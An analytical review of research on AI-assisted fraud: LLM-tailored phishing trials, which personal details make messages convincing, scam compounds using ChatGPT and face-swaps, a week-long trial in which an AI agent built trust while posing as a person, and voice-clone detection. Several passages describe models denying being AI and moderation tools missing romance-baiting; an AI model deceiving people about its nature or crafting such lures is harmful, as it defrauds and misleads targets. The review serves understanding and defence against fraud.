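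People were also more likely to act on messages that contained personal details. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues cite an experiment in which using information from recipients' social networks raised the success rate of phishing from 16% to 72%.

Even before AI, the effort behind a tailored message was never good evidence that it was genuine if the target was valuable enough to justify that effort. A payment like MacEwan University's would justify months of research. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Barracuda that tailored messages make up 0.1% of phishing emails but have a part in 66% of data breaches. If that is right, trusting a message because of the effort behind it was safe nearly all the time, but the exceptions played a part in most breaches. People could also overestimate the effort,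 since a job title can feel personal in an email even though a stranger can find it on a staff page in a minute.

Language models can research and write personalised emails for almost nothing, so personal details may stop helping everyone else tell genuine emails from fraudulent ones. If fraudsters personalised 60% of their emails, the same share as the genuine senders in the set that Parsons and colleagues used, personal details would carry no information about whether an email was genuine.

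Some details would still help a recipient judge who sent a message. If a stranger can't find a fact by searching, only someone who knows it, or who has broken into the account of someone who knows it, can mention it. The recipient then has to ask who could know the fact, whereas it used to be enough to ask who would have bothered to find it out.

### The trial at Braunschweig

Czybik and colleagues measured the effect of using software to research the targets of phishing emails. They sent test emails to 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig, in Germany, as part of the university's regular phishing training. They had found public information on the web about 4,010 of them and none about the other 3,731.

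Most of the people with public information (3,310) received an email tailored by language models. Software searched the web for each person's email address, and small models summarised the results and wrote a message based on them, usually about something like a conference, research collaboration or seminar. The researchers read every email before it went out and removed four.

A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote emails by hand for another 100 people, picked at random from the 4,010. The researcher had five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write each email, and used the same invented senders as the models.

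The remaining recipients were all 3,731 people without public information and 600 people with it, chosen at random as a control group. Each received one of two generic emails. One was a password notice from an earlier training exercise, which the researchers adapted to be about the university's file-sharing service. GPT-4o wrote the other, an invitation to a survey about communication within the university.

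| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Published click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by hand | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Tailored by models | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Generic, by hand | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, by a model | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |

The published 10.0% is a share of the emails sent, while the other three published rates are shares of the emails delivered. As a share of delivered emails, the rate for model-tailored emails was 10.4%.

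Preparing emails for all 4,010 people took about 50 hours on one graphics processor. The researchers put the cost at roughly $120 including the web searches, or $0.03 an email, not counting the work of building the software and reading its output. Writing by hand took seven minutes an email, so one person would have needed almost ten working weeks to write to the 3,310 people the models covered.

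### How much tailoring added

Czybik and colleagues report that tailoring made people 2.74 times as likely to click. They divided the click rate for all tailored emails (354 of 3,276), including those written by hand, by the rate for all generic ones (144 of 3,653). The abstract of the version published in the proceedings of the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026 still says that tailoring "almost triples" the click rate.

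BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where two of the researchers work, gave a different factor, 2.4, in *AI Goes Phishing*. That is 10.0% divided by the 4.1% for the handwritten generic email. Its subtitle nevertheless called the tailored emails three times as effective.

Both factors are too high because they compare different people. Only people with public information received tailored emails, but 85% of delivered generic emails went to people without public information. These two groups behaved differently even when both received generic emails. The table gives clicks as a share of delivered emails.

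| Email | People with public information | People without |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored by hand | 24.2% (24 of 99) | – |
| Tailored by models | 10.4% (330 of 3,177) | – |
| Generic, by a model | 6.8% (18 of 264) | 3.2% (47 of 1,471) |
| Generic, by hand | 4.9% (14 of 283) | 4.0% (65 of 1,635) |

Across the two generic emails, 5.9% of people with public information clicked, compared with 3.6% of people without. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about 1% of the time. One likely reason for the gap is that some addresses with no trace on the web belonged to people who had left the university or rarely read their email there. Of the generic emails sent to those addresses, 83% arrived, compared with 91% in the control group.

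The fair comparison is therefore among people with public information, between those who received a tailored email and those who received a generic one. Recipients of the model-tailored email were 1.5 times as likely to click as recipients of GPT-4o's survey invitation (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 2.4) and 2.1 times as likely as recipients of the password notice (1.25 to 3.5). Pooling the generic emails gives a ratio of 1.8 (about 1.2 to 2.5).

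So tailoring by these models probably raised the click rate, but the data give little support for a tripling and are also consistent with a small advantage over a good generic email. The intervals are wide because the control group was small, and only 32 people in it clicked.

Even the fair comparison mixes the effects of tailoring and topic. The tailored emails mostly offered something of professional interest, while the generic ones asked people to deal with a password or answer a survey. Bethany and colleagues found that topic alone can change click rates a great deal. Staff may also have learned to recognise the password notice, because they had received similar ones in two exercises in 2024, when 5.3% and 7.0% of recipients clicked. That would inflate the ratio of 2.1. A cleaner design would have had the models write an untailored conference invitation too.

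A week before the first email, the university told all staff that a phishing exercise was coming and instructed them to delete anything suspicious. Czybik and colleagues conclude that click rates in a real attack would be higher, citing an experiment in which people clicked more when nobody had warned them. That is reasonable, but the ratio of tailored to generic click rates would not necessarily be higher too. If the warning mainly put people on guard against familiar tricks such as password notices, it lowered the generic rate by a larger proportion than the tailored one, and the ratio would be smaller without it.

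The choice of models probably biased the result the other way. The researchers used open models small enough to run on their own hardware, both for privacy and to imitate a fraudster avoiding commercial services. ChatGPT produced better profiles when they tried it on a few people who had consented. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* describes a 2024 trial in which AI and human experts did equally well, so the gap between model and expert at Braunschweig may not be typical.

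People were 2.3 times as likely to click on the emails tailored by hand as on those tailored by models, with an interval from 1.6 to 3.4. This is the best-controlled comparison in the trial, because the researcher and the models wrote to the same kind of people, posed as the same invented senders and used the same information. But the 24.2% click rate for the hand-tailored emails comes from one expert writing to 99 recipients, and its interval runs from 17% to 34%.

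### Why people with longer profiles clicked less

The researchers expected tailoring to work better on people with more information about them online. They divided the recipients into three groups of roughly equal size by the length of the profile the model had written about them. People with long profiles were half as likely to click as the others. The table combines the two kinds of generic email, and the rates are again shares of delivered emails.

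| Profile | Tailored by models | Generic |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |
| Medium | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) | 6.6% (12 of 181) |
| Long | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |

Perhaps people with long profiles, who must include many established academics, are warier of phishing in general. But they clicked on the generic emails exactly as often as people with short profiles did. With ten clicks in each group, though, a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

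Czybik and colleagues blame the models, which they found paraphrased more and drifted from the facts when given more information about a person, making the finished email less concretely personal. Some of their measurements support this only weakly. The typical email repeated 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a short or medium one. Because these are shares of the profile, a long profile would also have contributed more words to the email. The theme of the email strayed furthest from the profile for people with long profiles, but not by much. By the researchers' measure, 70% of their emails had hardly any overlap with the profile, compared with 65% for short profiles.

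Mistakes could also explain the result. The researchers noticed that the models sometimes mixed up people with similar names, and each added detail is another chance for a mistake that the recipient would notice. If each detail had a 10% chance of being wrong, 19% of emails with two details would contain a mistake, compared with 41% of emails with five. Nobody counted the mistakes in the Braunschweig emails, so this explanation is a guess.

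The mail that recipients usually get may also matter. A professor with a long record on the web probably receives many unsolicited invitations to conferences and collaborations, and deletes most of them. An invitation might work better on an administrator with a short profile because it is unusual. If so, the models chose a poor topic for the people with the most information online, and a fraudster who chose a better one would not see the same drop.

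Whatever the cause, the finding weakens the usual advice to keep personal information off the web. The researchers conclude that having a lot of public information is not necessarily a vulnerability. Having none did keep people out of the group that received tailored messages. The search found nothing about nearly half the staff, although a more thorough one might have found something about many of them.

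### Text messages at Brigham Young University

*Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with students at writing tailored phishing text messages. In this pilot study at Brigham Young University, volunteers told the researchers about their job, their hobbies and a recent social media post. Students who had learned about phishing in class had 15 minutes to write up to four messages using these facts. GPT-4 wrote messages from the same instructions. The researchers discarded students' messages that were incomplete or obviously poor.

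At an interview, each of 25 volunteers received 12 printed messages about themselves, six written by students and six by GPT-4. The volunteers ranked the messages from most to least likely to make them click, then placed a marker at the point where they would stop clicking. The researchers sent none of the messages, so the click rate is the share that volunteers placed above the marker.

The click rate was 28% for GPT-4's messages (42 of 150) and 21.3% for the students' (32 of 150). The gap of 6.7 percentage points has a confidence interval from about −3 to +16 if each answer is treated as independent, which is a simplification because each person gave 12. The study's own analysis estimated that the odds of clicking were 1.43 times as high for GPT-4's messages, with an interval from 0.85 to 2.45, where 1 means no difference. If the two were equally effective, chance would produce a gap at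 least that large about 18% of the time. GPT-4 may have been better than the students, equally good or slightly worse.

The topic had a clearer effect. People said they would click on 38% of the messages about their job, 19% of those about a hobby and 17% of those about a social media post. All of these messages were tailored, so the use of personal facts alone doesn't explain why the job messages did better. The reason is probably that people expect messages about work and feel obliged to deal with them. Irrelevant details put people off. One volunteer had given up dancing and found it odd to receive an offer about it, and another had already rescued an animal and didn't want a second.

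*Raising the alarm* (2026), a September article in Utah's Daily Herald, reported the pilot's results without their uncertainty. It said that AI was often more deceptive than people and had "fooled people 28% of the time", and that the students had sent the messages to the participants. In fact, nobody received a message on a phone or clicked on anything. The 28% were volunteers who looked at a message on a sheet of paper and predicted a click.

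The article also reported that AI did as well as people or better around 80% of the time, but the researchers' 80.3% figure is the estimated probability that GPT-4's messages were better on average at getting clicks. It came from a Bayesian model, which starts from an assumption about the likely size of an effect and revises it using the data. The figure counts any advantage, however small, and leaves about a one in five chance that the students' messages were better. The same model gave only a 19.9% probability that GPT-4 raised the odds of a click by more than half.

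The volunteers could not tell who had written the messages. They guessed correctly 52% of the time, when guessing at random would give 50%.

### Which details convince people

Two surveys from 2026 examined the personal details used in such messages. The first, *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), recruited 180 working Americans who knew they would be judging simulated phishing. Each person gave their name, workplace, job title and duties, a coworker's first name, and a project the two shared. GPT-4o then wrote each of them eight emails, two at each of four levels of information. Participants rated how convincing each email was and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

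| Information given to the model | How convincing (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job duties | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Adding only a name and job title made no clear difference to whether people said they would open the link. When the message also included a coworker and a project, the odds were 2.3 times as high as with the workplace alone (interval from 1.5 to 3.4). A fraudster can find names and titles on a staff page, but usually has to search harder to learn who is working with whom on what. The details that are easiest to find therefore seem to persuade least, which fits the modest gain at Braunschweig.

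The way the model used the coworker's name may have been decisive. In 300 of the 358 emails at the highest level, a named person mentioned the coworker, for example to explain why they were writing. People said they would open the link in 47.3% of these. By subtraction, the figure for the other 58 was about 21%, lower than for emails that mentioned only the workplace. The model chose which emails took which form, so other differences between them could explain the gap. But people plausibly trust a stranger more when a colleague seems to vouch for them.

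The stated intentions are useful only for comparing levels. People who knew that every email was simulated phishing still said they would open the link in 37% of them, several times the rate at which Braunschweig staff clicked on model-tailored emails. The survey also included no genuine emails, so it can't show whether people became worse at telling phishing from ordinary mail.

When participants explained their judgments, about two-thirds of their comments on personal details said the details made an email more convincing, and a third said they made it less convincing. One email asked a participant who didn't write lesson plans to bring some. Another mentioned an events coordination team that the participant's workplace didn't have. The participants had supplied the facts themselves, so these mistakes came from what the model invented to connect them. A fraudster working from web searches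 would have the same problem and would also start with less reliable facts.

Of the 62 comments about the means of contact, 58 counted it against the email, typically because a request like that would have come through an internal messaging system or a phone call. Workplace habits like this rarely appear on a public page, so for now they are harder to copy than a job title.

In the second survey, Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues showed emails to 70 Americans without telling them the study was about AI. Half saw three emails that language models had tailored to strangers using the strangers' public Instagram posts. The other half saw three real targeted phishing emails from the APWG's collection. Everyone also saw two genuine emails from the archive of Enron, a defunct energy company. People rated how suspicious the emails seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. The AI-tailored emails averaged 2.75 and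 the real phishing emails 4.44. The group that saw the AI-tailored emails rated the genuine ones 3.11, slightly more suspicious than the AI-tailored ones.

The emails concerned other people, so participants couldn't know whether the details were true or the message fitted the recipient's life. They could judge only whether the sender seemed to have made an effort. The survey is therefore a poor guide to how the intended recipients would react, but a fairly direct test of whether people still find effort reassuring.

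The gap between 2.75 and 4.44 can't be attributed to tailoring alone, because the real phishing emails were also worse written. The three language models rated the language as natural in 51% of the APWG emails and practically 100% of the AI-tailored ones. Comparing the AI-tailored emails with each other avoids this problem, since all of them were fluent. Those that seemed more personalised also seemed less suspicious, with a rank correlation of −0.49. Seven of the ten emails that people found most suspicious had weak personalisation, compared with two of the ten they found least suspicious.

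Even this evidence has a weakness, because the same people rated personalisation and suspicion, and someone who distrusted an email may have rated it both less personalised and more suspicious. The emails also involved different kinds of fraud. Scare tactics and romantic approaches were among the most suspicious, and such messages plausibly come from strangers who know little about the recipient.

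### Losing the chance to compare

Tailoring can also weaken a check that doesn't depend on the text. In Nthala and Wash's study, Bob exposed a fake IT notice by asking whether his colleagues had received it too. But an invitation to speak at a conference would go to one person whether it was genuine or fake, so asking colleagues the same question would not have helped him judge it.

Reports of phishing may become rarer as well. Among people in the survey by Francia, Hansen and colleagues who would not have opened the link, 37% chose to report the least tailored emails, but only 28% the most tailored. They more often deleted the most tailored emails, which protects the recipient but doesn't warn anyone else. When a security team does receive a report, it can't find the other emails by searching for the same text, because each recipient gets a different version.

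Low-cost tailoring leaves traces that a single recipient cannot see but an organisation can find by comparing the emails its staff receive. At Braunschweig, the models wrote thousands of different emails but signed them with the names of about a dozen invented senders. When Czybik and colleagues tested the university's commercial security software on 3,949 of these emails, it flagged one. They point out that the repeated sender names would have been a reliable way to catch the rest.

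## Keeping a story consistent over weeks and on the phone

Romance fraud, in which someone pretends to love the victim to get money, can take months and hundreds of messages that all have to be consistent, whereas a phishing email only has to convince someone once. Nearly 59,000 Americans lost an estimated $697 million to romance scammers in 2024, an average of almost $12,000 each, according to *Love as Bait*, a review of research on these frauds.

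Inconsistency is a warning sign that takes three forms. The story may contradict itself or the facts, as when a man says he is an only child and later mentions a sister. The manner may not fit the person the fraudster claims to be, as when a teenage son texts in stiff, formal English. The voice or face may also not be that person's. None of these is proof, because honest people also misremember things and write differently when they are tired.

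### What victims noticed, and when

Cross (2021), in *Exploring romance fraud in an Australian context*, described 3,259 reports of romance fraud to Scamwatch, an Australian reporting service, between July 2018 and July 2019. In 509 of them (16%), people wrote about doubts that the other person was genuine. They tended to check by searching the internet or asking someone else. Some found the same photo online under several names. One person looked up a passport's serial number and found that others had reported it as fake, and another learned from an organisation that the man did not work there. Some found no trace of the person, which they also took as a bad sign.

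Fraudsters often had an explanation for missing evidence. In 463 of the reports they had posed as soldiers, and some cited military security as a reason never to make a video call, which kept the target from seeing that their face did not match the person they claimed to be.

VICE's *beware of the perfect gentleman* describes victims who contacted a man whose photos scammers had used. They had become suspicious because the story didn't line up, their supposed partner asked for too much money, or friends or relatives raised doubts. After a five-month romance, one woman had lost everything except her home by the time her daughter uncovered the fraud.

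In romance-baiting, where the fraudster uses the relationship to sell a fake investment, the discovery often came later still. Oak and Shafiq (2025), in *Hello, is this Anna?*, interviewed 26 victims, whose relationships with the fraudsters had lasted three to 11 months before things went wrong. The fraudsters' online profiles matched their stories, and three victims had video calls with someone who looked like the photos. Victims typically noticed a problem only after they had paid, when they tried to withdraw their money and couldn't get out the balance shown on the screen.

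Many victims of other frauds noticed nothing either. For *In their own words* (2023), Junger, Koning and colleagues surveyed 2,864 Dutch people about fraud in 2020. Of the 393 victims who answered detailed questions, 78% had noticed nothing that might indicate fraud, even in hindsight. Online shopping fraud was by far the most common kind, so the figure is an imperfect guide to long deceptions.

People seem to discover everyday lies in a similar way. Junger and colleagues cite a study in which people recalled a lie they had been told. They had discovered 32% of the lies through information from a third party and 18% through physical evidence. They detected only 15% at the time the lie was told, and discovered 40% more than a week later. If fraud works similarly, a target could learn the truth on the first day through a search or a phone call, but may wait a long time for the fraudster to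 slip up.

### How scam compounds keep a story straight

Much romance-baiting comes from compounds in Southeast Asia, where criminal gangs force trafficked people to work as fraudsters. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, researchers interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, mostly survivors of trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

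Workers first contact strangers and look for promising targets, then spend weeks or months building trust, and finally hand the targets over for the fake investment. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of staff worked on the first two stages, which consist largely of text conversation. The paper's summary applies that figure to scam labour in general, but it comes from this single division.

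Gangs had ways to avoid inconsistencies without AI. They gave workers scripts to copy and paste, and choosing the right persona reduced the number of questions workers had to answer. One survivor played a successful woman in the beauty industry because most men wouldn't ask for details.

Several people could play the same character. Insiders described a laptop with AI face-swapping software that let a team of men share one persona on video calls. Of the 145 insiders, 127 described systematic handovers between workers. The character's manner could change suddenly after a handover, which an attentive target might notice.

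Workers also dropped people who had little money, rarely replied or kept expressing doubts, to save time for better prospects. People who spotted a contradiction in the first week were likely to drop out or be dropped, so the victims researchers can learn from had probably noticed less than most targets.

AI has made it easier to keep a character's manner consistent. In 34 interviews from late 2024 onwards, every insider reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to translate, rewrite their drafts in a particular tone, and draft replies based on the earlier conversation. One said they spoke no English. At least three-quarters of the insiders reported synthetic faces or voices, including short face-swapped video calls to reassure a target. A language model that drafts from the whole conversation could also help a new worker avoid contradicting what the last one had said.

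Gangs could also generate photos with AI. One insider said that some people on a separate team did this, and that the team could immediately supply a photo to match whatever a worker had just claimed, such as a holiday at the beach. Web image searches exposed some of the fraudsters in the Australian reports by finding the originals of stolen photos, but a newly generated image has no stolen original to find.

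None of the insiders described a gang that had automated the whole fraud. They said trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for AI models. In the WIRED article *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026), one of the researchers added that gangs also collect ransoms for the people they hold. The interviews are rare evidence from inside these operations, but the researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so the proportions may not hold for the whole industry.

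### A week of texting with a person and an AI

The researchers then tested whether an AI could build trust on its own. They recruited volunteers from a university community and its networks, and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers did not know that one partner was a person and the other was an AI agent, which mainly used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Thirty-two people started and ten withdrew, leaving 22.

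Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks, but kept the relationship platonic. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to try a harmless app. Volunteers then rated their trust in each partner from 1 to 5.

| | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Try a productivity app the partner claimed to have worked on | Try a puzzle game |
| Complied | 46% (10 of 22) | 18% (4 of 22) |
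| Average trust rating | 3.78 | 3.31 |

If people trusted the two partners equally, a difference in trust at least this large would occur by chance only 0.7% of the time (p = 0.007). The AI's advantage was clearest on emotional trust, such as whether the partner would want to listen. One volunteer called the AI partner "a very good listener". The advantage was less certain on whether the partner would keep promises (p = 0.076).

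The evidence on compliance is weaker because only six more people complied with the AI than with the human. Chance would produce a gap that wide about 3% of the time if all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI, and 18% of the time if nobody complied with both. The AI's true compliance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 65%, and the human's from 7% to 39%.

The two requests also differed in ways that may have favoured the AI. Two days before its request, the AI had mentioned helping a friend improve the app, so it was asking for a personal favour. The other request, for a puzzle game, was easier to refuse without disappointing anyone. The researchers used different apps because two identical requests would have looked suspicious, but they could have separated the effect of the app from that of the partner by swapping the requests for half of the volunteers.

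The human partners may have been easy to beat. Greenberg's article describes the human partner as an expert in romance scams, but according to the paper, the partners were university recruits with six hours of training who did the texting as part of their regular work. They did not have a scam worker's months of practice or fear of punishment for missing a quota. Volunteers sent at least 70% of their messages to the AI, which was available all day and tried to restart the conversation after long silences. Some of the AI's advantage may therefore have come from effort that a busy person would not make but a coerced worker might.

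Trying an app is a poor stand-in for sending money. It cost the volunteers nothing, and their partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, so the volunteers had good reason to think the request was safe. Real gangs usually build up to large payments by showing victims fake profits and letting them make small withdrawals, and someone willing to try an app might well stop at any of those steps. The 46% is therefore not an estimate of how many people would lose money, and the AI's lead might shrink or grow once money was at stake.

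The trial is better evidence about building trust, the stage before the request. In the compounds, workers who build trust hand the target to a specialist, so an AI that can build trust over a week could replace some of their work without asking for money.

### The mistakes people forgave

The AI forgot one volunteer's name and introduced itself to someone a second time, but volunteers accepted its simple excuses about being forgetful. Others became suspicious because it seemed to know so much. One asked whether it was using AI to answer, and believed it when it claimed to be typing between work projects. Only one volunteer concluded without help that a partner was an AI, according to Greenberg.

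After the trial, the researchers told volunteers that one partner had been an AI and asked which, and 20 of the 22 chose correctly. The researchers suggest hindsight bias, meaning that people reinterpreted oddities once they knew about the deception. That may explain why the answer felt obvious, but it doesn't explain why so many people were right, since random guessing would produce 20 correct answers less than one time in 10,000. The conversations must have contained real signs of the AI that almost nobody had used before they were told.

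The question gave volunteers two advantages that a target of fraud does not have. They knew that exactly one partner was an AI, and they had a human partner for comparison. Someone texting a single stranger has to first think that the stranger might be an AI, much as the IT experts Wash interviewed had to remember that an odd email might be phishing.

Asking a stranger whether they are an AI is not a reliable test. The researchers put five such questions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic instructed to play a human, 20 times each, and none admitted to being an AI. In newer tests that Greenberg reports, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still never admitted it. ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 did when the questioner objected that using AI to deceive people was unethical. When simply asked whether they were a bot or an AI, ChatGPT admitted it in fewer than half of conversations and Claude never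 did.

Anthropic told WIRED that the study did not reflect its current safeguards and that Claude Opus 5 had responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance scams. The researchers replied that those simulations probably included the pitch for a fake investment, which is much more obvious than the friendly conversation before it.

Software that looks for harmful messages has the same difficulty. The researchers tested three moderation tools on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations that stopped before any request for money. One tool, Llama Guard 3, flagged 98% of simulated tax scams, but none of the three correctly flagged any romance-baiting conversation, and the few messages they did flag were harmless. Each message looked fine on its own, so any warning would have to come from how the whole conversation developed.

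A week is also short compared with the months that real frauds take. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about longer conversations, but with the roles reversed, because its language model poses as a victim to collect evidence about scammers. In one example, the system kept up a conversation for 28 days as Jason, a 53-year-old software engineer. The scammer moved from Truth Social to WhatsApp, sent photos, and on day 12 pressed Jason to install a fake trading app. When the researchers stopped replying, the scammer wrote, "I'm very worried about you".

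This is one conversation with a pilot version, and people oversaw the system throughout. Scammers also have a reason to overlook a potential victim's odd replies, because they hope to be paid. But a lonely person who has found an attentive friend may also have a reason to overlook that friend's odd replies.

### Whether listeners recognise a cloned voice

A caller's voice can reveal that they are not the person they claim to be. Voice cloning, in which AI imitates a particular person's speech from recordings, could remove this warning sign, and it is already cheap. In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in a primary election. The imitation came from a service that cost as little as $5 a month, according to *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington,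 Cooper and Farid, 2025).

Barrington and colleagues used the same company's software to clone 220 American voices. They played pairs of clips to 304 people and asked whether both came from the same person, without mentioning AI. The typical listener said yes 83% of the time when one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, compared with 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two real people with similar voices. The clones were imperfect, but they sounded much closer to the person they imitated than a human soundalike did.

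Another 300 people heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tests with 50 listeners in each experiment, who could hardly tell clones from real voices.

| Experiment | Real voices judged human | Clones judged human |
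|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 67% | 39% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | 62% | 58% |
| Lavan and colleagues, with other AI voices added | 72% | 70% |

The difference may be partly because Lavan and colleagues edited breaths, hesitations and background noise out of both real and cloned speech, which removed much of what might have distinguished the two. A fraudster could also discard poor recordings, but would have less chance to do so in a live conversation.

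Even at the better of these detection rates, listening for a cloned voice would give little protection. Suppose one call in 20 used a cloned voice, which is surely far too high for most people. Listeners as good as those in the study by Barrington and colleagues would suspect 61% of clones and 33% of real voices, so a voice that sounded artificial would have a 9% chance of being a clone, up from 5%. At the rates in Lavan and colleagues' first experiment with clones, the chance would be 5.5%.

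Convincing voice clones also make people doubt real voices. Lavan and colleagues played the same 40 real recordings in two experiments, mixed with AI voices. People judged 81% of the real recordings human when the AI voices were invented ones, which were easier to spot, but only 62% when the AI voices were clones.

Clones were less convincing in newer work. *VIPBench* (Tang, 2026) collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners about recordings of 100 public figures. When listeners heard a clone and a real recording of the same speaker, they judged the two to be different people in 41% of responses, but still accepted them as one person in the other 59%. Listeners may have already known some of these voices, which would make an imitation easier to notice, and the clones may also have been of different quality.

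None of these experiments tested the most important case, a parent hearing what sounds like their own child. Lavan and colleagues point out that people who know a speaker well may do better than strangers. But every listener in these tests was concentrating on the voice, while a frightened parent would be thinking about the emergency.

Barrington and colleagues found that people trying to tell AI voices from real ones often mentioned background noise, but it had no significant effect on their accuracy. The worst performers relied on breathing as much as on intonation, while the best paid more attention to the pace of speech. Training may not help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not make the listeners better at telling AI voices from real ones.

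Longer and less scripted speech was somewhat easier to judge. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, typical accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones, though Barrington and colleagues could not separate the effects of scripting and length. They suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. But the clones in the experiment repeated what real people had said, so it did not test how well an AI improvises answers. The better reason to ask questions may be that the caller could get a fact wrong.

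### What a cloned voice adds

Emergency scams, in which someone poses as a relative or friend who urgently needs money, worked before cheap voice cloning existed. In the Dutch survey, 387 people had encountered this kind of fraud in 2020, typically through WhatsApp, and 44 of them, about one in nine, lost money. A scammer who texts doesn't need to imitate a voice, and one who calls without a clone can blame a bad line or crying for sounding wrong.

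Among 126 people who avoided losing money to a supposed relative or friend, 47% relied on what they knew about that person. They said things like "my daughter would never ask me for money", or noticed that the writing style was unusual for them. These accounts suggest that a cloned voice might help the fraudster by reassuring someone who noticed the odd writing and asked to speak to the person, though it would not make an implausible request more believable.

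Barrington and colleagues cite a 2024 CNN report about a finance worker who paid out $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. According to CNN, the worker had suspected that an earlier message about a secret transaction was phishing, but the people on the call looked and sounded like colleagues. The imitation mattered because the worker treated the call as a check on the message.

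It is hard to know how many other frauds have used a cloned voice, because the experiments suggest that victims can't reliably tell whether AI produced what they heard. Someone might mistake a crying stranger for a grandchild and later conclude that the voice was cloned, while other victims might never suspect that they heard a clone. Recordings would be better evidence, but few people record their calls.

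A fraudster posing as a bank employee only has to sound like a plausible stranger, not like someone the target knows. Some Dutch near-victims mentioned a foreign accent among the signs of fraud, and an invented AI voice could remove it. Like spelling mistakes, an accent was always an unfair sign, since many real bank employees have one. In experiments by Lavan and colleagues, listeners judged about 40% of invented AI voices to be human, even when they knew that some of the voices were artificial.

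Voice cloning helps a fraudster least when the target hangs up and calls the relative on a number they already have, because the target is then no longer listening to the imitation. One Dutch near-victim said they had "checked by calling her", and about a fifth of those who resisted a supposed relative or friend had contacted someone else. But a familiar voice might make people feel they have already checked. The listening experiments could not measure this because nobody asked the listeners for money.

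## What kept targeted people from losing money

For *Exposed to Scams*, DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a non-profit. Of these, 47% never engaged with the fraudster. They hung up, ignored the email or closed the link. Another 30% engaged but lost no money, and 23% lost money.

These shares come from a sample that doesn't represent the public. The researchers invited more than 90,000 people, and fewer than 2% gave usable answers. Many people who ignore a scam never report it, and those who do are probably more interested in fraud than most. Respondents' median loss was $600, compared with $152 in the Bureau's own report for 2018, perhaps because people who had lost more were more eager to tell their story.

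### Knowing the scam beforehand

DeLiema and colleagues asked the people who had not lost money what had helped them. Respondents could give several reasons.

| Reason | Never engaged | Engaged but lost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Felt something was not right | 49% | 71% |
| Knew how scammers operate | 49% | 25% |
| Knew about this type of scam | 30% | 12% |
| Had experience with scams | 19% | 11% |
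| Researched the offer | 17% | 26% |
| Checked the scammer's background | 10% | 16% |

People who knew about scams tended to stop at the start. Near-victims knew less about scams, and most of them got out because they became uneasy. Only about a quarter of them looked into the offer.

Among everyone surveyed, 9% of those who had already heard of the scam lost money, compared with 34% of those who hadn't. Part of that gap may come from the kind of scam rather than from knowing about it. Many people have heard of callers who pose as tax officials, and few pay them, while many people pay fake online shops, which may be so new that nobody has heard of them.

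An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 100 people report tax calls and 100 report fake shops, that 3% of the first group and 47% of the second lose money, and that knowing about a scam protects nobody. If 80 of the people who got tax calls had heard of the scam, but only ten of the shoppers had, then 8% of the people who knew about the scam would lose money, compared with 39% of those who didn't, an even wider gap than the real one. DeLiema and colleagues do not compare people with and without knowledge within each type of scam, which would show whether knowledge made a difference.

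There is better evidence that knowledge helps people recognise fraud. In an experiment by Burke, Perez-Arce and colleagues (2021), short online lessons made American adults better at recognising fraudulent investments. The effect faded but lasted at least three months. However, people who can recognise a fraud in a test may still pay a persuasive fraudster.

The Dutch survey has less of a problem with self-selection, because Junger and colleagues invited a random sample and 79% responded. They asked people to describe, in their own words, how they had avoided the most memorable attempt to defraud them in 2020. Of the 934 who gave a usable answer, 69% had recognised the fraud from what they knew about fraud. Another 28% had noticed facts that were wrong, such as a debt they didn't owe or a bank they didn't use, and 26% had simply distrusted it. (Some gave more than one reason.)

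Junger and colleagues concluded that knowledge is the best strategy and that other strategies raise the risk of loss. Of the people who mentioned some form of knowledge, 15% had lost money or data to fraud that year, compared with 36% of those who didn't. Of the people who had verified the story by searching online or contacting someone, 27% had lost money or data, compared with 17% of those who hadn't.

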